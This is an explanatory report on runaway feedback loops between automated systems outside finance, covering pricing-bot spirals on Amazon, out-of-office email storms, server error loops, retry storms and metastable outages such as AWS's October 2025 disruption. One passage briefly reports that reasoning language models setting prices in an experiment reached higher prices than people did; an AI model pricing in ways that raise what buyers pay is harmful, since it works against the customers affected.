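# Runaway feedback loops between interacting automated systems outside finance

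## What is a runaway loop between automated systems?

A runaway loop between automated systems is an unplanned exchange in which programs or machines keep reacting to one another, so that the reactions grow, repeat without end, or push each side into constant change. An automated system here is software or a machine that senses and acts repeatedly without a person approving each action, such as a pricing program, spam filter, driverless taxi or web crawler. Different people build and run these systems, often without knowing which other systems theirs will meet. The best-known cases come from financial markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reconstructs one of them, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which the market plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. This report covers cases outside finance.

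### Amplifying and damping feedback

A microphone, an amplifier and a loudspeaker in the same room can form a runaway loop. The microphone picks up a voice, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker plays it. Some of that sound travels back to the microphone and goes round again, and if enough of it returns, the system howls. Pointing the loudspeakers away from the microphone reduces the returning sound but doesn't eliminate it, because walls, floor and ceiling still reflect some of it, as van Waterschoot and Moonen explain in *Fifty Years of Acoustic Feedback Control* (2011).

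A thermostat is also part of a loop. The furnace warms the room, and the thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace off when the room gets too warm. The returning effect therefore opposes the change that caused it (damping feedback). FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a textbook on feedback and control, describes this as measuring the difference between an actual and a desired value and acting to correct it. The same page defines feedback more broadly, as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. The microphone's loop also meets that definition, but its returning effect adds to the original disturbance (amplifying feedback).

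Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that cybernetics, the young science of self-regulating systems, had focused on loops that correct deviations, as a thermostat does, and neglected loops that amplify them. In one of Maruyama's examples, water collects in a crack in a rock, freezes and widens it, and the wider crack collects more water. In another, a farmer settles at a random spot on a uniform plain. Other farmers follow, then a tool shop, a food stand, a village and eventually a city. A historian who looks for the geographical feature that put the city there will find none, and the first farmer's choice explains little. The city grew because each arrival attracted more. A runaway exchange between machines may likewise start with a tiny, ordinary event, so investigators who search for one faulty step may not find one.

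### Loop gain

Whether a disturbance dies out or takes over depends on the loop gain, the factor that multiplies the disturbance each time it travels once around the loop. Below 1 it shrinks, and above 1 it grows. Small differences around 1 matter a great deal because the multiplication compounds: after *n* rounds with a loop gain of *g*, a disturbance of size *d* has become *d* × *g*ⁿ. Starting from a disturbance of 100 units:

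| Loop gain | After 10 rounds | After 25 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 259 | 1,083 | 11,739 |

If each round multiplies the disturbance by 0.9, almost nothing remains after 50 rounds. At 1.1, the disturbance grows to 117 times its original size, and it keeps doubling about every seven rounds until it reaches a limit outside the formula, such as the loudspeaker's maximum power. Fifty rounds take about seven weeks at one a day, which leaves time for somebody to notice, but less than a minute at one a second. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect more instability where automated agents act fast, because their human overseers have less chance to react.

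A loop gain just under 1 is not entirely safe either. If the disturbance is continuous, like a voice speaking into the microphone, each new sound adds to what remains of the earlier ones, and the total settles at 1/(1 − *g*) times the input, or ten times for a gain of 0.9. Sound engineers hear this as ringing before any howl begins. Van Waterschoot and Moonen report a recommended safety margin of 2 to 3 decibels, which means keeping the loop gain below roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

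For howling to occur, the loop gain must reach 1 at some frequency, and the returning wave must be in step with the original at that same frequency, so that the two add up. Rooms return some frequencies up to 10 decibels stronger than the average, so a hall can be quiet at nearly every pitch and howl at one. Software loops may well be similarly uneven, in which case two programs could interact without trouble for months and then run away on an unusual input.

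Damping feedback can also go wrong if the correction is too strong. In the arithmetic above, a correction is a negative factor. With a factor of −0.5, an error of 100 becomes −50, then 25, then −12.5, and fades. With a factor of −1.1, it becomes −110, then 121, then about −133, swinging further each time. A loop built to keep things steady can therefore produce the same kind of growth as a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

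### Escalating loops, repeating loops and adaptive races

In an escalating loop, each round makes the next one larger or more severe, as when two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a textbook to $23.7 million. Microphone feedback is also an escalating loop, and loop gain describes this kind of loop well.

A repeating loop continues without growing or achieving anything. Wikipedia's maintenance bots are the standard example. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) found them undoing one another's edits, sometimes for years. Each action triggers about one more, so the loop gain is about 1. Such a loop is easy to overlook because it doesn't grow and the only damage is wasted work.

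In an adaptive race, the two sides or their developers keep changing their methods in response to each other, as spammers and the makers of spam filters do. Maruyama described a biological version in which predators eat the moths they can see, leaving better-camouflaged moths to survive. The predators that survive are then those with sharper eyes. Both species keep improving over the generations, but neither gains an obvious advantage over the other.

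In spam and similar contests, the filtering and sending are automatic, but people often make the changes. One programmer notices that messages have stopped getting through and writes a new trick, then another notices the trick and writes a new rule. Because the loop is only partly automated, it moves at the speed of the programmers and is weaker evidence about what machines do on their own. However, such a contest can also run without people. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which learning agents played hide and seek against each other and developed sophisticated tool use and coordination through the competition alone.

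One form of loop can turn into another. For example, an operator who discovers a repeating loop and reprograms one system to act last may start a race.

### What counts as a case

A runaway loop occurs when at least two automated systems respond to each other's output and produce an effect that neither operator wanted. Two programs that never exchange messages can still form a loop through something they both read and change, such as a price list or a road.

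These conditions exclude several kinds of failure that look similar. A single program can get stuck in its own loop, for instance by repeating a failed step forever, but its owner can find both the cause and the fix inside that program by testing it alone. Hammond and colleagues similarly exclude from their catalogue any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system.

Many copies of something can also fail at once because of one shared fault. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the rubber O-ring seals off their oil plugs. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the incident to show how a common cause defeats backup equipment. There was no loop, because no engine was reacting to another. The same is true when thousands of copies of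 a program crash on the same bad update.

One way to tell the difference is to break the connection between the systems, or imagine breaking it. If one engine had stayed on the ground, the other two would still have leaked. But if one of two programs in a loop stops responding, the exchange ends, even though nobody has repaired anything. Some cases are mixed. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with similar strategies and information can all act at the same moment, which can itself create instability.

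Deliberate sabotage doesn't meet the condition that the effects be unwanted. When an attacker's machines flood a website with requests until it collapses, the attacker wants the collapse. Spam is a less clear case because the spammer means to defeat the filter. It still qualifies as an adaptive race because neither side wants the race itself, with its endless work of keeping up. But the condition is harder to apply to spam than to the case of two booksellers, neither of whom was trying to harm the other.

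### How two working systems make a failing pair

A system can fail even when none of its parts has broken. Dulac and colleagues give an example from spaceflight. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal. Its engineers had written the onboard software to treat such signals as touchdown, because they had been told that was what the signals would mean. The software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both performed correctly, but nobody had accounted for how one would affect the other.

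In the lander, the influence ran one way, from the legs to the software. In a loop, each system affects the other, and two well-behaved systems can together produce behaviour that neither shows alone. Suppose a heater with a target of 22 degrees and an air conditioner with a target of 20 share a room. The heater adds a little power every minute that the room is below 22, and the air conditioner does the same every minute that it is above 20. Control engineers call this integral action, and FBSwiki describes it as the way to make sure that the remaining error goes to zero. Alone, the heater would settle at 22 degrees and the air conditioner at 20. Together, if they adjust at the same rate, they hold the room at about 21. The heater is then always a degree short of its target and the air conditioner always a degree over, so both keep adding power until each runs at its maximum. The two devices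 form an escalating loop even though each is designed to damp deviations. Because the room stays at a steady, comfortable temperature, the thermometer doesn't reveal the problem, which first shows up in the electricity bill.

When two systems form a loop, whether it runs away depends on the loop gain, which is the product of the factors by which each system multiplies the signal. A program that multiplies its input by 1.5 is harmless when paired with one that multiplies by 0.6, because the loop gain is 0.9. If the second program multiplies by 0.8 instead, the loop gain is 1.2, so the signal grows with each pass and the loop runs away. Each operator knows at most one of the two factors. Similarly, an amplifier's manufacturer knows its product but not the hall where it will be used, and the hall can determine whether the amplifier howls with feedback.

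A guarantee about one learning system may not hold once a second is added. Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns, through trial and error, which actions bring the most reward. Under modest conditions, a single program using it will provably settle on the best policy. Hammond and colleagues point out that when several learners with partly conflicting aims use Q-learning, they can cycle without ever settling.

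Two common engineering precautions do little against runaway loops. Testing a system alone cannot reveal a loop that requires another system, and Hammond and colleagues observe that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation. Backup components also help little because, as Dulac and colleagues argue, they protect against random breakage, and nothing has broken in these accidents. For example, a second air conditioner in the room would only have raised the energy bill.

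Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and affect one another quickly. Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because designers can loosen the connections between parts. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into separate sectors, limits the handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. But this remedy requires someone with authority over the whole system. When two programs with different owners interact by accident on the open internet, nobody has that authority unless the platform's operator takes it on.

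## How did two pricing programs value a textbook at $23.7 million?

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. The book was out of print, but Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first suspected a joke. But the two sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings, and the next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

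By that evening bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as the day before. Eisen kept watching and worked out that profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and that some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The pattern held for the following week. Eisen saw only the prices, not the programs, but a ratio that repeats to six decimal places while both prices climb is hard to explain any other way.

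### Why each rule made sense alone

A seller who owns a copy wants the lowest price on the page without cutting its price more than it has to, and profnath's rule does this by charging $9.98 when a rival charges $10.00. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because a seller who always charges more seems unlikely to make a sale. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book, had listed it because profnath had, and was counting on its longer record of good feedback to attract a buyer. It would then buy a copy elsewhere to fill the order, and the extra 27% would cover that purchase and leave a profit. Bordeebook may instead have charged more simply because buyers trusted it more. Popescu's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce* describes rules that do this for sellers with better ratings than their competitors.

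Under either explanation, the rule works as long as the rival's price has a sensible basis. If a person at profnath had chosen $40, bordeebook would have asked $50.82, and if a person at bordeebook had chosen $50, profnath would have asked $49.92. With both programs running, each price depended only on the other, so the fifteen used copies listed on the same page had no effect.

### Ten cycles

One full cycle multiplies the dearer price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. From there the two rules produce these prices, in millions of dollars:

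| Cycle | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The calculated price after ten cycles is within $50 of the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the multipliers is enough to explain the difference.

The price peaked on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's copy dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The ratio was still about 1.27, so bordeebook's program had kept its old rule and the change had come from profnath's side. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed, but he didn't know who. If profnath had only reset its price and left its rule running, prices would have started climbing again.

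The price climb may have gone unnoticed for a long time. Starting from $134.97, the more expensive copy would need about 41 daily cycles to reach $2.2 million. If the climb began near that price, it ran for almost six weeks before the researcher in Eisen's laboratory looked for a copy. Nobody buys at such prices, so there are no orders to prompt a seller to check the listing.

### Two multipliers

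Suppose one seller always charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's. The loop gain is then *ab*, so prices rise exponentially if *ab* is above 1 and fall toward zero if it is below 1. Eisen likewise concluded from the fly book that an upward spiral needs only two sellers whose factors multiply to more than 1.

Profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, so any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have sent prices up. The actual markup of 27% only made them rise faster. For prices to fall despite that markup, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%.

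If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the loop gain is 0.9801, and the price halves in about 35 rounds. A £20 item falls to a penny in about 380 rounds, which would take more than a year at one round a day, or a little over six hours at one a minute. If each seller instead undercuts the other by a fixed penny, the price falls by 2p a round.

Sellers can stop either kind of spiral by tying at least one price to a quantity that the loop cannot change. For an upward spiral, the simplest choice is a fixed maximum price. If bordeebook had set a maximum of $200, its price would have risen from $134.97 to $171.20 and then to $200, and profnath's would have settled at $199.66. One seller's ceiling is enough to stop both prices from climbing, but it doesn't ensure that they are good prices, since they depend on where the ceiling happened to be set.

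A minimum price likewise stops a falling price. If two sellers undercut each other by 1% and have minimum prices of £10 and £8, their prices fall until the first seller stops at £10 and the second settles at £9.90. Competition should produce roughly this result when one seller has lower costs, provided that the minimums reflect the sellers' costs.

The loop also disappears if one seller ignores the other's price and charges, for example, cost plus 20%, because that seller's multiplier is then zero. Popescu suggests that a better-rated seller could charge a fixed amount *y* plus a share *z* of the competitor's price. If the competitor charges *a* times the result, the better-rated seller's price settles at *y*/(1 − *az*), as long as *az* is below 1. With $30 for *y*, 0.7 for *z* and profnath's 0.9983 for *a*, it settles at about $99.60. Even a price of $23.7 million would fall back to that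 level, because each round removes about 30% of the excess.

### The penny listings of 2014

For about an hour on the evening of 12 December 2014, goods from independent sellers on Amazon's UK site cost as little as a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a service that adjusts prices automatically. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that one video-game retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers paid £146.59. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that the glitch affected up to 75 million items and more than 2,000 sellers.

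This looks like the fly book's price spiral in reverse, and some accounts treat it that way. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes this to a "self-reinforcing loop" but gives no source. Popescu similarly describes a rule that kept pricing items slightly below competitors' while nobody checked.

A fault in one program is the likelier explanation. RepricerExpress's chief executive said in a statement printed by ChannelX (2014) that a problem with the service had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon. The company also told customers, in emails quoted by Channel 4 News, that the issue was with its own software. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* reports that the software went below the minimum prices sellers had set, which it was never supposed to do. This is the strongest evidence of a fault, because undercutting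 alone would have stopped at those minimums.

The company was still looking for the cause two days later, so a fault may have disabled the minimum prices and let ordinary undercutting push prices down. The program may instead have sent out wrong prices directly, which could have happened even to a seller with no rivals, but none of these reports describes such a seller. Either way, the event began with a fault, whereas both of the booksellers' programs worked as intended.

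A price slide at another repricing service, Informed Repricer, had a clearer cause. In April 2018 the company changed its program slightly to prevent database delays, according to its post-mortem, which is reproduced in Pingoru's *Informed Repricer incident* (2018). Amazon gives one seller of each product the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase button. After the change, the program could no longer tell when its own customer held the Buy Box, so it kept cutting the customer's price to win a position the customer already had. This could happen without a second pricing program. Engineers issued two patches that failed and found the cause only four days after the first complaint. About 200 users had the problem, but this time prices stopped falling when they reached the users' minimums.

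### What studies of repricing have measured

Well before the fly book, Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart of IBM argued in *Shopbots and Pricebots* that once buyers used software to compare prices, sellers would need software to set them. By the mid-2010s, automated pricing was common enough for outside researchers to measure. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, recorded sellers' prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over four months in 2014 and 2015. They looked for sellers whose prices tracked a target, such as the lowest price on the page, and found 543 who were very likely using algorithms. Prices were significantly more volatile on products with such sellers. The study mentions the fly book as an example of programs interacting unexpectedly, but volatile prices do not necessarily spiral upward as that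 book's did.

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a later paper in *Management Science* that used data from inside the market, finds that firms cut their prices by 16.93% when they start using repricing tools, and that market prices fall by 9.67%. The two-multiplier model predicts this downward pressure when undercutters meet, but prices did not collapse. Repricing companies have also developed "resetting", which means regularly raising the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Where a product had fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both competitors' and market prices by 11.4%. Prices can then fall in small steps and jump back up, so that the loop repeats instead of escalating. These cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

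Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) write in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that simple rules are still far more common in online retail than self-learning programs. In their experiment, participants used a dashboard modelled on commercial ones to choose a starting price, one rule for when they held the Buy Box, another for when they didn't, and an instruction for prices that would go out of bounds. Two participants' rules then competed for 50 periods, at whole-number prices from 2 to 10. These few options allow 67,068 distinct strategies.

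On average, prices stayed roughly level during a match. They could only move between 2 and 10, so the experiment does not show how often prices would run away without such limits. It is better evidence of what happens when tool makers try to prevent price wars. Commercial services warn their customers about price wars, and most of the features the experiment borrowed from these services, including the warnings, raised prices. The average price was highest when participants could pick a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. Language models with reasoning abilities, given the same dashboard, reached higher prices than people did. Sellers may therefore avoid a downward spiral while buyers pay more.

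### How common are the spirals?

Eisen thought his laboratory could not have stumbled on the only case. That is plausible, but the studies that measured pricing can't confirm it, partly because Chen and colleagues chose best-sellers, which have many more sellers than a typical product. An upward spiral is more likely on an obscure item with two sellers, because no third seller has a steady price for the programs to follow. It also requires one seller to deliberately charge more than the other. Downward spirals should start more easily, because undercutting is the usual strategy, but they lose the seller money and so attract attention sooner.

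Price limits have probably done most to contain both kinds. Popescu notes that almost all repricing tools let sellers set a minimum and a maximum. Amazon, which can act on every listing at once, has added its own limits. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* describes a policy that Amazon UK announced days before the penny listings and planned to introduce in January 2015. Sellers would no longer be able to opt out of all price-error checks at once. They would have to set a minimum and maximum for each product or let Amazon deactivate listings that its default rules flagged. One reader of ChannelX objected that setting these limits could take weeks for a seller with thousands of listings. Amazon also notifies sellers of potential pricing errors, supplies reference prices to help find them, and may deactivate a listing in serious cases.

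## Why do automatic replies and retries multiply?

Two out-of-office programs can form a loop as easily as two pricing programs. Suppose Ana turns on an automatic reply and then emails Ben, who is already away and has an automatic reply on too. Ben's program replies to Ana, Ana's program treats that reply as new mail and answers it, and the exchange continues until somebody intervenes or a mail server fails. Each message triggers exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1 and this is a repeating loop.

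Two automatic email replies set off a loop at the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC) in 1997, according to MUSC's *How to kill your e-mail ‘loopy’ behavior*. An employee set up an automatic reply on a Friday, announced his holiday by email and left. One recipient had an automatic reply too. By Monday morning the two computers had exchanged thousands of messages and the university's mail system was barely working. Even one message a minute would produce about 3,800 between five on Friday afternoon and eight on Monday morning. The university's email administrator said that such loops had occurred about half a dozen times in three months.

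### Three responders on one mailing list

A mailing list can turn this repeating loop into an escalating one, because it sends every message to every member. Suppose three members are away, and each has a program that answers every message on the list except its own. When somebody posts a question, all three programs reply to the list. Each reply triggers the other two programs, so the 3 replies produce 6 more, and those 6 produce 12.

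| Round | New replies | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 5 | 48 | 93 |
| 10 | 1,536 | 3,069 |

The loop gain is the number of responders minus one, so it is 1 with two responders, as with Ana and Ben, and 2 with three. With four responders it is 3, and the tenth round produces 78,732 replies. The list also delivers each reply to every member, so with 500 members the 3,069 replies in the table become about 1.5 million deliveries.

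A single automatic responder is enough to create a loop if it answers its own messages. In August 2022, an out-of-office reply went to a mailing list run by RIPE, a forum for internet network operators. The list software, the second automated system in the loop, only passed messages on. It sent the reply back to its author's address, where the out-of-office program answered it again. One list received 477 copies, according to a message in RIPE's archives.

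Removing one participant doesn't always stop the looping. Williams (2001), in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders*, describes a loop that sent 5,000 messages to a new list before anyone caught it. Williams deleted the member whose program was sending the replies, but the member's mail server then appeared to start a loop with the address that handles requests to join or leave the list.

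### How mail standards break the loop

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out rules for programs that answer mail. It is better known as RFC 3834, its number in the series that contains the internet's technical standards. Its safeguards stop the loop at different points.

One safeguard is for automatic responders to add the header line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" to their messages. Other responders should not answer any message that carries such a line. Ben's program would mark its reply, Ana's would detect the mark, and the exchange would end after one automatic message. But this works only if one program adds the mark and the other checks for it. Newer mail senders need to follow the same rule, including AI agents, which can also end up answering the same email repeatedly.

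Another safeguard is to send automatic replies without a return address. Besides the "From" line that people see, an email has a return address to which mail systems send delivery reports. Moore recommends that automatic responders send their replies only to this address, and allows them to leave it empty on the replies they send. A program that follows the same rule then has nowhere to send an answer. The safeguard fails if the program answers the "From" address instead.

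A program can limit how often it repeats a reply without any cooperation from the other side. An out-of-office program should not send the same response to the same sender more than once in several days, and the suggested default is seven days. In the mailing-list example, each program would reply once to the person who asked the question and once to each of the other two programs, so the storm would end after 9 messages, at the second row of the table.

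Out-of-office programs should also reply only when their owner's address appears among the recipients. A message to a list normally names the list instead, so a program following this rule would not reply to it. The rule would have prevented the three-responder storm.

Mail servers also use a hop count as a defence. Each server that handles a message adds a line to its header, and a server can reject a message that has too many of these lines. This stops a message from circulating forever between two mailboxes that forward everything to each other. It doesn't stop Ana's and Ben's programs from replying to each other, because every reply is a new message and its count starts again.

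These rules work only if programs follow them. The RIPE loop happened 18 years after the standard appeared. According to the message about it, the program was at fault for answering mailing lists, having no waiting period and replying to its own reply.

### Human reply-alls

People can also produce a mail storm. On 14 November 2016 an IT consultant in the English health service emailed what she thought was a group of fewer than 20 people. A configuration error sent the message to every NHSmail account in England, about 840,000 in total. Recipients pressed "reply all", and the system generated 500 million emails in 75 minutes, according to Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017).

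The total is far larger than in any of the automatic storms above, mostly because the list was so large. If every reply went to all 840,000 accounts, about 600 replies, or one for every 1,400 people on the list, would produce 500 million emails. Most people who read a message choose not to answer it, but an automatic responder without safeguards answers every time, so two of them can keep replying to each other even if no one else receives the messages.

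### Servers that answer error messages

Network servers can form the same kind of loop as two out-of-office programs. Suppose a server receives a message it can't interpret and returns an error message. If the other server can't interpret the error message, it returns one of its own, and the exchange can continue indefinitely.

In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) found about 296,000 servers on the public internet that could enter such loops, in billions of possible pairs. Their institution, the German information security centre CISPA, explains in *Loop DoS* that a loop sustains itself, so even an attacker who started it couldn't stop it. The network's limit on how long a packet may travel doesn't stop it either, because each reply is a new packet with a new limit, just as each automatic reply starts a new hop count.

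Pan and colleagues knew of no attack that had used such a loop. Their finding shows that many servers are vulnerable, but not how often loops occur by accident. They first learned how each server responds to different messages, then combined the results in a graph and searched it for pairs whose responses would keep triggering each other. The method is useful beyond this case because it can reveal a loop before the two servers exchange any messages.

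### How retries turn one request into 64

When a program asks a server for something and gets no answer, it usually tries again. A second attempt often succeeds, because many failures are brief or affect only some of the machines. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes retries as "selfish", because the program that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. If the server is failing because it is overloaded, every retry adds to the load.

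Retries multiply when several layers of software each make them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a web page that calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database keeps failing:

- The web page sends 4 requests to the front end.
- The front end sends 4 requests to the back end for each of those, or 16.
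- The back end sends 4 queries to the database for each of those, or 64.

If three layers each make up to four attempts, one click can produce 4³ = 64 queries. The programmers of each layer may consider four attempts modest, and none of them chose 64. The Amazon Builders' Library gives an example with five layers and three attempts at each, which makes 3⁵ = 243. These maximums occur only if every attempt fails, but an overloaded database may well reject nearly every query.

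Retries that multiply along a chain become a feedback loop only when the extra requests cause more failures, which then cause more retries. This flood of repeated requests, called a retry storm, keeps the service failing.

Google illustrates how retries multiply with a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers retry them a second later. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then rejects 300 a second after that. Each rejected request causes only one retry, so the loop gain is 1, but every second the server also receives 100 more new requests than it can handle, so the total keeps rising. An excess of 1% can therefore grow into a serious overload within minutes, unless the callers stop retrying.

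### Overload that outlasts its cause

Google warns that if rejecting a request takes work, retries may keep a server overloaded even after demand returns to a level that caused no trouble before. If rejecting requests took no work, the retry storm should end once the number of new requests fell below the server's capacity.

Suppose that the server in the example can serve 10,000 requests a second, that rejecting one takes a fifth as much work as serving one, and that demand has dropped to 9,000 new requests a second. What happens next depends on how many retries are still circulating:

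| Retries each second | Total requests | Served | Rejected | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 13,000 | 9,250 | 3,750 | Retries decrease |
| 5,000 | 14,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | Retries stay level |
| 6,000 | 15,000 | 8,750 | 6,250 | Retries increase |

With 4,000 retries a second, the server recovers by itself. With 6,000, it uses so much capacity rejecting requests that it can't keep up with the 9,000 new ones, although it could serve them easily if the retries stopped. The same server with the same demand can therefore work normally or stay overloaded, depending on what happened a few minutes earlier.

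*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this pattern metastable failure, an overload that persists after its trigger has gone because something in the system sustains it. In a retry storm, the trigger might be a burst of visitors or a broken machine, and the retries sustain the overload. Before the trigger, the system is in a "vulnerable" state, in which it works well but cannot recover from a large enough disturbance.

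Operators often run systems in a vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle.

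The 2021 paper used simplified examples from Facebook and did not count real cases. Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. Huang (2022), a slide presentation of the study, gives the number of reports as more than 600. They added one failure from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained 11 of the 21 failures found in public reports. At least 4 of the 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, were metastable. One failure at IBM lasted more than three days.

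The pattern recurs in severe outages, but these numbers don't measure how common it is among all failures. Companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents, many reports leave out necessary detail, and the researchers had to use their judgement, marking several cases as only plausible. The share of AWS outages is perhaps the most informative figure because it has a clear denominator, although 15 outages is a small sample.

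Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, welcomed the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems (Brooker, 2021). The howl of the microphone and loudspeaker supports his objection, since it also continues after the voice that started it has stopped. The newer work has mainly added evidence about software and a common name for failures that engineers had called retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion.

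*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to components that each restore stability on their own but disturb one another when combined, like the heater and air conditioner sharing a room. In the paper's model of a retry storm, a server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A second program repeats any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The backlog clears after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one it grows without limit, even though demand has returned to 30. This happens partly because the server spends its time acknowledging repeats of requests it has already served.

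This account also covers failures that don't look like overload. In one incident at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept rising and falling, which a monitoring system that checked only for slow responses could miss.

### How engineers contain retries

The usual remedies resemble the ones for email. A program can limit how many times it retries, as an out-of-office program limits replies to each sender. Google also suggests a limit for each process, such as 60 retries a minute, after which further requests fail. A server can label an error as "overloaded" so that callers don't retry, much as an automatic email can be marked as automatic. If only one layer retries, the retries don't multiply, and one click produces at most 4 database queries instead of 64.

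Programs can also use exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. This alone may only postpone the problem, because thousands of programs that failed at the same moment will also retry at the same moment. Adding a random delay, known as jitter, spreads out the retries.

In the model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, exponential backoff eliminates the metastable failure, but they prefer that the server process original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting that backoff causes. They criticise the standard emergency response, turning away some of the traffic, because it treats the symptom. This criticism is fair as a point about design, but during an outage operators may have no quick way to change the programs that are retrying, especially if other companies wrote them. Huang and colleagues found that operators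 reduced the load directly in more than 55% of their cases.

Retries are hard to control partly because the programs calling a server have almost no way to agree on the right number, according to the Amazon Builders' Library. AWS has therefore built a limit on retries into the software kit that its customers use, starting in 2016. In September 2026, engineers at Uber described a system called error ownership, which they built to prevent and contain retry storms. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and imitation services to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

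### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in northern Virginia disrupted AWS for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* lets readers separate the fault that started the outage from the overload that prolonged it.

The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes act in an unlucky order. DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, updates its internet address records automatically. One program writes plans for these records, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, carry them out. AWS runs three so that the others can continue if one fails.

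That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its old one, which the other Enactor then deleted as part of clearing out outdated plans. This left DynamoDB's main address with an empty record, so programs could no longer find the service. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, and people had to fix it by hand.

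This interaction between automated systems was not a runaway loop, because it happened only once and did not grow. Engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the failure began, and customers could reach the database again by 2:40.

Recovery then created a new problem at EC2, the AWS service that rents out computing capacity. A management program there keeps a "lease" on each physical server and must renew it regularly. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the database failure. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, resulting in what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

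This fits the definition of a metastable failure well, although AWS doesn't use the term. The trigger was gone and the servers were healthy, but the repeated attempts kept the program from making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for the situation. At 4:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28, three hours after the repair that should have ended the collapse, the program had renewed every lease.

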